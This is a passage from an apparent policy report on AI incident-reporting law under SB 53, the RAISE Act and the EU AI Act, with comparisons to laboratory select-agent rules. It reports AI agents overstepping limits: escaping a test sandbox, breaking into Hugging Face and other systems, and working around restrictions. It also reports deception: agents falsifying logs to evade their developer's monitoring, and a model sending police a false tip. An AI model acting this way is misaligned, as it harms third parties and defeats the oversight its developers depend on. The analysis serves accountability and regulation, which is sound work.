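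The exclusion appears only in the deception category. If a model escaped from a test and caused someone's death, the developer would have to report a loss of control, even though the escape began in an evaluation. Within the deception category, the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena read it this way too, noting that OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure offensive hacking skills on a specific task in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

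The agents faked logs of their own activity, which OpenAI needed to supervise them. OpenAI can argue, more plausibly than press accounts suggest, that this deception was part of what it set out to elicit, since hackers routinely cover their tracks and a test designed to bring out hacking skills might be expected to bring out falsified logs too. But testing whether a model can deceive the defenders of a practice target doesn't show whether it will deceive the company running the exercise.

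KQED also wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Assembly's background paper similarly lists death, bodily injury and more than $1 billion in damage. Both leave out the deception category, the only one that could have applied.

### Whether the intrusion demonstrated greater catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena thought this element would be the hardest to satisfy. They wrote that autonomous hacking ability makes a model's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in AI capability. An intrusion that hurt nobody and cost little seemed to them far from an event with mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

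There are other reasons for doubt. The Assembly paper quotes Politico as reporting that most skilled hackers could use the techniques, although the models worked much faster. Lindsay stressed that the conditions did not represent how OpenAI deploys its models, because the filters were off. OpenAI also stopped the tests and disabled the prototype once it discovered the activity.

The point about deployment is weaker than it seems. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it includes risks from testing. If OpenAI routinely removes its safeguards for tests, what its models do without them is part of that risk.

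However, the intrusion combined several dangerous abilities: the agents escaped confinement, coordinated with one another, broke into a real company and falsified their records. OpenAI did not stop them. The same abilities could do far more damage if directed at a hospital network or an electricity company. The agents' modest aim is only partly reassuring, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target. In November, Singer and colleagues described once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented, citing models' unauthorized access to outside databases as an example.

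Less than a month after the staff's conference talk, according to Fortune, OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model. Its assessment makes a large autonomous attack harder to dismiss as unforeseeable, though it concerned Astra's abilities and does not prove what the July agents could have done.

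The facts public by September therefore made the case for reporting considerably stronger than it had been in July. The first three elements were probably met. The fourth was still arguable, and a lawyer for OpenAI would have focused on it. Arnold and Llerena object to having such a test at all, because a developer often needs to investigate before it can tell whether an incident involved deception or indicates greater risk. They argue that reports are meant to bring out that information, so the law should not require developers to have it before a report is due.

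### The Office of Emergency Services' answer

At the hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He had already told the committee that the state's information came from voluntary public disclosure, and that no existing legislation had required the companies to report.

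In CalMatters' transcript, he does not go through the four categories. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: the thresholds for a developer's size and spending, and either injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. Her list omitted deception, and Snow did not correct it. Earlier in the hearing, she had also applied the casualty and damage figures to loss of control, although that category requires only one injury.

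Snow was answering at a hearing, not issuing a formal decision with reasons, and he spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. His office may have considered the deception category and concluded that the known facts did not meet it, which would have been defensible in early August.

In a further explanation, published by Mission Local on 9 September, a spokesperson for the office said that the act was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, and it would justify not requiring a report when criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, but it does not explain why a developer need not report that its own models broke out of a test and falsified their logs. The METR report was public by then, but the quoted explanation does not address deception.

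Snow also told the hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and had briefed developers on their duties under the act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI also called for a stronger version of the act, which it had once opposed.

A report might have added little to what the state could already read, because SB 53 requires only a short description and a few basic facts. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the act would have produced. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a brief report would leave unanswered, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

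But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public account describes the agents' actions in much more detail than the company's.

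### Earlier drafts and SB 1047

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill could be triggered in several ways. Governor Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53 and that the law was designed to be updated as threats change.

Wiener is probably right. The intrusion fits two events on SB 1047's list: autonomous behaviour that no user requested and a critical failure of controls. Neither requires deception, so OpenAI could not have avoided a report by arguing about why the agents faked their logs.

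Under SB 1047, the event would still have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which raises much the same difficulty as SB 53's fourth element. The bill would therefore have removed only one of OpenAI's two main arguments. The company could still have argued that an intrusion in search of test answers did not make mass casualties or $500 million in damage any more likely.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have applied more clearly than either. Its deception category had no risk test, so OpenAI would have had to report once it knew that its agents had falsified logs to get around its monitoring. The draft also counted damage to money or property as harm from a loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report even if every log had been accurate. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair a serious breach, and Arnold and Llerena write that the intrusion imposed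 "a real cost on an uninvolved third party". The September 2025 amendments removed both grounds for reporting ten months before the agents broke in.

### Whether OpenAI reported it in Europe

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the intrusion under the EU AI Act. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The statement as reported does not name these authorities, which could include the EU's AI Office or could all be American.

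Article 55's duty to report was already in force at the time of the intrusion, but the provision on fines took effect a few weeks later. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, describe enforcement of the Act as still to come.

It is uncertain whether the intrusion was reportable under the Act's own definition. As far as is known, it killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's losses might count as serious harm to property if they were large enough. If the agents had reached the personal data of people in Europe, the provider might also have had to consider whether this infringed fundamental rights.

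The voluntary Code of Practice fits better because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that harm nobody. A provider that follows the code would have had good reason to treat a break-in by its own agents as such a breach. The provider could perhaps have questioned whether the duty to report extended to an unreleased prototype, but the other model involved was already public.

### California's lawsuit

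State attorneys general asked for information that incident reports had not supplied. In August, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed the company, and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November.

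California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta treats this as evidence of poor monitoring.

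According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knew of. The state says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

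The complaint's introduction does not explain what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. The 80 events could be serious intrusions, cases where agents briefly exceeded their permissions, or both. An event was reportable to California as a loss of control only if it injured somebody. Some could still have fallen under the deception category, depending on details the state says it did not receive.

Those details matter for one event in the complaint, in which swarms of experimental agents allegedly attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Because the developer was itself the victim, the deception category is easier to apply here than to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had disguised their activity to get past OpenAI's monitoring, only the risk element might have remained in doubt. If they had found a weakness and used it openly,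 there would have been no deception and nothing to report under this category, however much access they gained.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state wants a court to stop the alleged practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53.

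OpenAI disputes the portrayal of it as secretive. In a statement to CNBC, which Smalley quotes, a spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. The spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The company also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to.

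No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI disputes the charge of obstruction in general terms but does not address the figure of 80 in the quoted passages. Its reply is strongest on the Hugging Face intrusion, about which it has published a good deal, but the state's complaint about missing information mainly concerns the other incidents.

The lawsuit is also in tension with the position of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which said in August that the attack did not meet the threshold for a short confidential report. Bonta describes the same attack as entirely foreseeable and warns that future losses of control could endanger almost any service that uses a computer or the internet. The two positions are legally compatible, because a company can act unfairly or create a nuisance without causing a critical safety incident. But if Bonta's description of the danger is accurate,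 it supports the view that the intrusion demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's disclosures

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake, while Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The organisations whose systems it entered had names very similar to those of the practice targets.

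According to Guru, none of these cases fits the deception category, because the models believed they were still in the exercise and did not deceive Anthropic to get around its controls. If anyone received false information, it was Claude. Guru also says that at least one of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report about it whatever it had done.

Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

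Working around a restriction may meet the second element of the deception category, subverting a control. The first element is met only if the model also misled Anthropic, but an agent can openly try a second route to a website. Minimal effects make an increased catastrophic risk harder to demonstrate but do not rule it out.

One of the incidents did involve a false statement. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The tip could clearly have deceived the police, but SB 53's category covers only deception of the developer. The site marked the message as spam. If officers had believed it and injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic would have had to consider whether the model was above the computing threshold and whether the tip was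 a loss of control, but the lie would still not have made the incident reportable.

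## Who decides that an incident is reportable, and when the clock starts

Under SB 53, each developer makes the first decision about whether its own incidents are reportable. Anthropic, for example, told the August hearing that it had decided none of its three intrusions fitted the law's deception category. A developer that decides an event qualifies must explain why in its report to the state, but one that decides an event does not qualify doesn't have to explain the decision, record it or tell anyone that the question came up.

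Developers can therefore settle the meaning of an unclear definition in private. A court interpreting "materially increased catastrophic risk" would hear both sides and publish its reasons, but a company's lawyer and safety manager might settle the point in an afternoon. If they choose a narrow reading, the state never sees the case that would have tested it. The Office of Emergency Services gave its view on the Hugging Face intrusion only after the companies involved had made the attack public.

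Laboratories also classify their own accidents, but federal officials expect them to report when they are unsure. The select agent rules require a report in one kind of uncertain case. Laboratories often kill a pathogen with heat or chemicals so that they can study it safely, and sometimes the treatment fails. Each laboratory's Responsible Official, who must ensure that it follows the rules, has to investigate the failure. If the official cannot find the cause, the regulation in eCFR requires an immediate report to the CDC or APHIS.

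### The words that start the clock

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but does not define discovery. Suppose that on 1 March an engineer notices that an AI agent's activity log doesn't match the network traffic. On 10 March a safety team establishes that the agent rewrote the log to hide a forbidden download. On 31 March a committee of lawyers and managers concludes that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The report is due on 16 March, 25 March or 15 April, depending on which of these counts as discovery.

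The middle date, 10 March, seems best, because by then the company knew what the agent had done and only had to decide how to classify it. The earliest date is hard to defend, because a mismatch in a log could be an ordinary fault. The latest date, 31 March, has some support in the wording, since the developer must discover a "critical safety incident" and nobody had concluded before then that this was one. But that reading would let a slow committee put off the deadline indefinitely.

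New York's RAISE Act deals with this problem more directly. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the enacted text of the Act's reporting duty, gives a developer 72 hours to report after either "a determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The report would be due on 13 March if the safety team's findings were enough for a reasonable belief, or on 3 April if the 72 hours ran from the committee's determination.

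The act does not specify which date applies when the two differ. The earlier one makes more sense, because the wording about reasonable belief would have little effect if a developer could always wait for its own determination. That wording also sets a more objective test, based on what a reasonable person would believe given the known facts. The developer still applies the test first, but the attorney general could later argue that the developer should have reached its conclusion sooner.

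The select agent rules start the clock "upon discovery" and do not define the term either. This usually matters less, because laboratory incidents such as a missing vial or a needle through a glove are easier to recognize. Infections are harder to recognize, since weeks can pass before anyone connects an illness with the laboratory.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. For most incidents, the report is due no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider is still investigating the cause. Where applicable, the clock can also start when the business using the system becomes aware of the incident, which may be before the provider does.

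| Rules and type of incident | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Select agents: theft, loss or release | Discovery | Immediate notice, then Form 3 within 7 days |
| California: any critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | 15 days |
| California: incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that it poses this risk | 24 hours |
| New York, from 1 January 2027: any critical safety incident | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
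| New York: incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that it poses this risk | 24 hours |
| EU high-risk systems: most serious incidents | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood; awareness for the outer limit | Immediately, and within 15 days of awareness |
| EU high-risk systems: a death | An established or suspected causal link; awareness for the outer limit | Immediately, and within 10 days of awareness |
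| EU high-risk systems: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Awareness | Immediately, and within 2 days |
| EU general-purpose models: Article 55 | Not specified | Without undue delay |
| EU general-purpose models: voluntary code | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other listed harms |

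California and New York require the same brief report, but California's ordinary deadline is five times as long. Both states let a developer amend its report later, so it can file before finishing its investigation. The EU also accepts an incomplete first report under Article 73. The EU's voluntary code calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

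The 24-hour reporting duties in California and New York apply only to critical safety incidents, so the developer has to classify an event as one before the shorter deadline matters. The 24-hour notice may go to a different authority, such as the police, instead of the office that collects ordinary reports.

A US rule on medical records shows how a legislature could define discovery. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), an organisation is treated as having discovered a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. What any member of staff knows counts, unless that person committed the breach. A hospital therefore cannot delay the clock by keeping the news from its managers or neglecting its logs. California's act has no such provision. New York's reasonable-belief test comes closer, but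 it still requires the developer to have learned the facts.

### Why a duty to report needs a duty to look

A developer that does not monitor its models will discover few incidents, so it can honestly report few. If 100 reportable incidents occur, and developers detect 40% of them and correctly classify 60% of those, the state receives 24 reports. Classifying every detected incident correctly would raise the total only to 40, because developers did not detect the other 60.

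A reporting duty on its own can discourage monitoring. Each new detection system costs money and may uncover events that the company must report, while a competitor with poorer logs has less to disclose. Most developers do have good reasons to monitor their models apart from the duty, such as protecting their own systems.

The select agent rules address this by requiring laboratories to check for problems. A laboratory must keep inventories and audit them at set times. It must also inspect every registered room each year, document the results and correct any deficiencies. Anyone with approved access to select agents must immediately tell the Responsible Official about a theft, loss or release, or any sign that someone has altered the records. The laboratory must give staff the contact details of two federal hotlines that take anonymous reports. Federal inspectors may arrive without warning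 and copy any relevant record.

These checks can miss a theft. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined them in a 2009 report on high-containment laboratories. One of its cases was the flask of anthrax spores that the FBI linked to the letters that killed five people in 2001. The flask originally held a litre of liquid with 30 billion spores per millilitre. Someone could have taken a little and replaced it with water. Experts told GAO that even if staff had counted the spores, normal counting error could have hidden a loss of up to 5%, or 1.5 trillion spores from a full flask.

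Whether an incident is reported can depend on one worker, as a case at the same laboratory shows. In December 2001 a colleague told Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whom the FBI later named as the sole culprit in that year's anthrax mailings, that she might have come into contact with anthrax spores. He took samples from the shared office and later decontaminated her desk and computer. He did not record the incident or tell his superiors, and later acknowledged that this violated protocol. Ivins died before trial, so no court tested the FBI's case.

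Inspectors also have limited time. According to GAO, the CDC's part of the program had 25 inspectors in 2004 for 415 registered laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. By 2008 it had 28 inspectors for 1,362 laboratories, so the number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to about 49. GAO found no evaluation of how this affected the quality of oversight.

California requires much less of AI developers. Under SB 53 (in AGORA's copy), a large developer must follow its own published framework, including the part on identifying critical safety incidents. A developer that commits to reviewing agents' logs daily violates the law if it stops after a month. If it committed only to "encourage staff to raise concerns", it could comply easily but would detect very little.

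The act gives the state no power to inspect developers and does not require outside audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to an earlier version would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

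European rules go further in requiring companies to look for incidents. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and businesses that use those systems will have to tell the provider about any serious incident they identify. Article 55 already requires providers of general-purpose models to track serious incidents, and the voluntary code suggests using sources outside the company, including police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The code also encourages providers to make it easier for customers and others to report problems.

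The AI Office can request documents from these providers and evaluate a model itself. These powers are weaker than unannounced laboratory inspections, but they give the regulator a source of information besides the provider's own reports.

### An unreported infection at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into an airborne mist. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a disease with flu-like symptoms that can become severe. The worker was an experienced microbiologist but usually worked with tuberculosis and had no training in *Brucella*. Investigators concluded that the bacteria entered through her eyes while she was cleaning the chamber used in the experiment, because her protective glasses did not fit tightly.

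Nobody noticed the accident when it happened. CDC inspectors made a routine visit to the university 13 days later and recorded 47 departures from the rules, but found no sign of the accident. The worker fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had the flu. She remembered the *Brucella* work only when a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood. The state's public health laboratory confirmed the infection on 16 April, according to GAO's testimony to Congress in October 2007.

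Until the worker was diagnosed and told the appropriate university authorities, the university could say that it had not discovered a release. The rules then required immediate notice, but the university sent none. In November 2006, GAO's staff met with all the key officials who knew about the incident and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, and the officials did not mention the incident.

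The university reported the infection in April 2007, about a year after the diagnosis, because the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, had found evidence of it through public records requests. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007), the CDC inspected from 16 to 18 April, stopped the *Brucella* work on 20 April, and extended the order to every select agent at the university on 30 June. GAO describes the extended order as the first of its kind to cover a whole institution. The university agreed to pay a $1 million fine in February 2008.

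A confirmed *Brucella* infection from laboratory work is an occupational exposure on any reading of the definition, so the definition does not explain why the university failed to report it. The university's dispute over *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever, was a real disagreement about classification. About half the people *Coxiella* infects show no symptoms. Blood tests had found raised antibody levels in several workers, which suggested past infection, and the university had not reported these results. According to AVMA, the workers with raised levels made up 17% of the personnel who had been in laboratories where researchers studied the bacterium.

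The university reported these results in April 2007 but then changed its position. One worker had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the bacterium was present, and another believed the exposure had happened many years earlier. The university stopped reporting results from workers who felt well. It told the CDC that raised antibodies should count as an exposure only once symptoms appeared, although the rule did not require harm.

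CDC officials disagreed. They thought the exposures had happened at the university and waiting for symptoms could endanger workers and the public. The disagreement led the CDC and APHIS to clarify the rule in January 2008, when they published guidance that included a scenario on raised antibodies. This happened only because inspectors investigating the *Brucella* case had found the blood tests. If the watchdog group had never requested the records, the university's narrower reading might have gone unnoticed.

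The *Brucella* infection would probably not be reportable under the select agent rules today, because the university was working with the three species that the Federal Select Agent Program has since removed from its list.

### A loose breathing hose in Wisconsin

In December 2019 a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was working with ferrets and a laboratory-engineered strain of H5N1 bird flu when the hose on their powered respirator came loose. The hose carries filtered air from a fan to the wearer's hood. University staff first judged the incident not reportable, and the university did not notify the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, until February 2020. The journalist Alison Young brought the case to wide attention in USA Today in 2023.

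Highly pathogenic bird flu is a select agent, so one question was whether the failure had caused an occupational exposure. The loose hose was a safeguard failure, but it didn't show that any virus had reached the researcher, so staff who looked for evidence of contact could conclude that there had been no exposure.

The university had a separate reporting duty under the NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Institutions that receive NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all of it, including projects funded by others. At biosafety level 2, a laboratory must immediately report spills and accidents that lead to overt exposures. At level 3, which applied to the ferret work along with additional precautions, it must immediately report those that lead to "overt or potential exposures". Institutions have 30 days to report other significant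 accidents, illnesses and violations.

The word "potential" makes it much clearer that the loose hose was reportable. If a respirator fails in a room with infected animals, the wearer may have breathed in the virus, and the laboratory does not need to prove that they did. The staff's first decision shows that even fairly clear wording leaves room for private judgement, because someone still has to decide whether a possibility is too remote to count.

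The NIH Guidelines also require the laboratory to report such accidents to its biosafety officer and to a biosafety committee, at least two of whose members have no other connection with the institution. The committee is not a regulator, and GAO's 2009 report criticises the wider system for relying on self-policing. But the outside members have less reason than the research team to hope that an accident is not reportable. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the developer to review a decision not to report.

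### Whether self-classification can work

The best argument for letting developers classify their own incidents is that they hold the logs, know what instructions an agent received, and can ask the engineers who set up the test. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own test logs. If companies had to send every anomaly to California officials for classification, the state's staff would spend most of their time on software faults.

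Penalties give developers a reason to report incidents honestly. New York will fine developers up to $1 million for a first failure to report, the same maximum as California, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. California's SB 53 penalises the failure to report, so a company that reports an accident promptly is not fined under the act merely for having had it.

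A manager who wanted to hide a clearly reportable incident would also need every engineer who had seen the logs to keep quiet. SB 53 protects covered employees who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

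These arguments are fairly convincing for clear cases but much weaker for doubtful ones. A company that reads "materially increased" narrowly and keeps its lawyers' advice on file does not think it is concealing anything. To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to learn of the event and then show that it met the definition, largely from evidence the company holds. An employee who disagreed with the lawyers might also hesitate, unsure whether the company had broken the law or just interpreted it differently.

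The fines are small for the companies that face them. Even for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty in California is less than one day's revenue. If the developer thought the chance of detection was one in ten, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the civil penalties in California and New York do not apply to them.

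At Texas A&M, the suspension of research seems to have mattered more than the fine. Most earlier penalties for select agent violations had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that the university's president proposed paying $1 million so that its biodefense research could resume sooner. SB 53 does not let the state suspend a developer's work for failing to report.

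Severe consequences can also discourage reporting. GAO's 2009 report lists fear of punishment and embarrassment among the reasons laboratories don't report incidents, along with not realising that an infection came from the laboratory. An AI developer might similarly worry that a report would help the attorney general sue it, as California has since sued OpenAI. The public can't see these reports, but officials may share them with other parts of government.

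Outsiders exposed the Texas A&M infection, and journalists have also brought an AI incident to light. In September 2026 Mission Local cited a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the incident, so OpenAI may not have violated the law by not telling the state. But the state had no procedure for learning about the incident and checking whether the law covered it.

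Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, said at the hearing on 10 August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." An absence of reports could mean that no critical safety incident had occurred, that developers had failed to detect one, or that they had detected one and decided it did not qualify. The act gives California no routine way to tell which is true.

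## How many failures each definition brings to regulators

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of AI incident reports yet. But US laboratories have reported thefts, losses and releases of select agents for more than twenty years. Their reports make it possible to estimate how many failures a regulator would miss if only harmful failures had to be reported.

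### Select agent reports since 2004

In 2012, three CDC officials, Henkel, Miller and Weyant, published a study of the reports that laboratories had sent to the CDC or APHIS from 2004 to 2010. *Pathogen Security*, a later review of the rules' effects, gives their total as 727 reports, 639 of releases and 88 of losses. No laboratory reported a theft.

Only one of the 88 reports was a confirmed loss. A sample of *Coccidioides immitis*, a fungus that causes valley fever, went missing during one of 3,412 transfers between laboratories. The FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

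The releases were more serious. According to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), they led to 11 infections among laboratory workers: six with *Brucella*, four with the bacterium that causes tularemia, and one with *Coccidioides*. None of the workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,000 people had permission to handle select agents in each of the seven years, so the rate was 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers a year.

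The government has published yearly figures since then. The 2018 figures are in the *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022), an official memo that Judicial Watch obtained through a records request. The 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's tenth annual report.

| Period | Thefts | Losses | Releases | People infected or ill after a release |
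|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 0 | 88 | 639 | 11 |
| 2018 | 0 | 8 | 193 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 | 0 |

The program agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the 2024 releases carried little or no risk of exposure. In 224 others, the laboratories gave 945 people medical care, such as antibiotics, blood tests or monitoring for symptoms.

Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 release reports (70%) and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received care (93%). They include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench before anyone knows what is in it. The program would have missed all of these releases and people if only registered laboratories had to report. SB 53 has a similar gap, because hospitals and banks that only use a model do not have to report.

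### What a harm condition would have hidden

If laboratories had to report a release only when it infected someone, at most 11 of the 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 (1.5%) would have remained. The number could be lower, because one accident can infect several people. A rule that required illness would have produced no reports in 2018 or 2024, when nobody fell ill.

The same figures give a rough idea of how long a regulator that hears only of infections might wait before learning of any containment failure. Let p be the share of failures that infect someone. The chance that one failure infects nobody is 1 − p, and the chance that n failures all infect nobody is (1 − p)^n. In that case, the regulator would know about none of them.

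From 2004 to 2010, p was about 11/639, or 1.7%. The table gives the chance that the regulator receives no reports if p is 1.7%, much lower, or much higher.

| Containment failures (n) | p = 0.1% | p = 1.7% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 35% |
| 40 | 96% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 18% | Under 0.01% |
| 200 | 82% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

If each release has a 1.7% chance of bringing a laboratory to the regulator's attention, a laboratory could have 40 releases and still have an even chance of going unnoticed. The 230 registered laboratories reported 83 releases in 2024, or about one per laboratory every three years. At that rate, an average laboratory would take about 110 years to have 40.

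The calculation assumes that every failure carries the same risk, that the outcome of one does not affect the next, and that laboratories notice and report every infection. None of these assumptions is quite true. Suppose releases never infect anyone at half of all laboratories, because of the organisms they handle, and 3.4% of releases cause an infection at the other half. The average is still 1.7%, but the chance that no infection is reported after 100 failures at a randomly chosen laboratory rises from 18% to about 52%. Infections that doctors mistake for flu would raise that chance further.

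The share of reports that involve an infection also depends on how many minor accidents laboratories report. Henkel and colleagues counted 16 reports in the first year of their study and 269 in the last. If infections had been spread evenly over the seven years, at about 1.6 a year, they would have made up 10% of reports in the first year and 0.6% in the last, with no change in the danger to workers.

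Something similar probably explains the more recent figures. If 1.7% of releases still caused infections, the chance of no infections from the 466 releases of 2018 and 2024 would be about 1 in 3,000. Laboratories may have become safer or quicker to treat people, but they may also be reporting more accidents that were never likely to infect anyone. The later reports also count illnesses rather than infections, so they could leave out an infection without symptoms.

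### Why the laboratory rate does not apply to AI

There is no good reason to think the 1.7% figure applies to AI. Whether a needlestick causes an infection depends on the organism, the dose and the worker's immune system, which change little from year to year. But the harm from an AI agent that escapes its limits depends on its abilities, its aims and the systems it can reach, and developers release more capable models every few months.

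The laboratory figure also measures the risk that remains after treatment, because many exposed workers receive antibiotics before they can fall ill. A developer can shut down an agent that has broken into another company's network, but has no comparable remedy for the victims if the agent has already copied their files or damaged their systems.

AI failures are also less independent of one another than laboratory accidents such as pricked fingers. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so they may all do nothing harmful for months and then all respond badly to the same kind of request. Regulators could therefore predict little about the next failure from the number that caused no injury, and they could not tell from p whether it would injure one person or thousands.

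Nobody has the numbers needed to calculate p for AI. That would require counts of failures and of the injuries they caused, and an injury caused by a stolen model may never be traceable to the theft. Yet the chance that a regulator receives any reports depends heavily on p. If a developer lost control of its agents 80 times, as California alleges of OpenAI, a regulator that is told only about injuries would have a 92% chance of receiving no reports if p is 0.1%, but a 0.02% chance if p is 10%.

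### Failures that officials could not find in their own records

In June 2014, researchers at the CDC treated anthrax samples with chemicals meant to kill the bacteria. They then moved the samples to a laboratory with a lower safety level, where staff planned to test equipment for detecting pathogens. The treatment had not worked reliably, and up to 70 staff may have come into contact with live bacteria, although nobody had spilled anything or torn a glove. The CDC blamed the accident mainly on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016).

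When GAO asked the select agent program how many inactivation failures had occurred from 2003 to 2015, the program identified 10. GAO then found 11 more in the program's own database of incident reports. The containment condition had therefore brought all 21 cases into the program's files, but officials had missed 11 because the reporting form had no entry for failed inactivation, so they could not search for it. The NIH at first knew of no cases involving genetically engineered pathogens, but GAO found four on forms the agency had already received.

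None of the 21 failures infected anyone, according to the agencies, so the government would have received no reports of them under a rule requiring illness. GAO did not treat 21 as the true total. Laboratories had no general federal duty to report failures involving organisms that were neither select agents nor genetically engineered. In one case, researchers failed to kill tuberculosis bacteria, and only their own laboratory knew. The main federal guidelines also did not define inactivation, so researchers could disagree about whether it had failed.

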